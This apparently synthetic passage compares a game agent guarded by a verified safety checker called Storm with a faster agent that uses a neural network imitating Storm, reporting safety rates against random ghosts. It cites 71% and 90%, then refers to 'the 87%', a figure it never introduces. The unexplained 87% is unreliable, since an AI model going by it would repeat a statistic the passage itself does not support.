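The faster agent loses the proven guarantee that Storm's advice gives for each move, because the network that imitates Storm can allow a move that Storm would have blocked. When the agent used the network's advice only at the root, it stayed safe in 71% of games, down from 90% with Storm. The 87% is a test result and applies only to ghosts that move at random. A developer who needs the guarantee could use the network inside the tree and still call Storm for the move at the root, which would take eight seconds per move.
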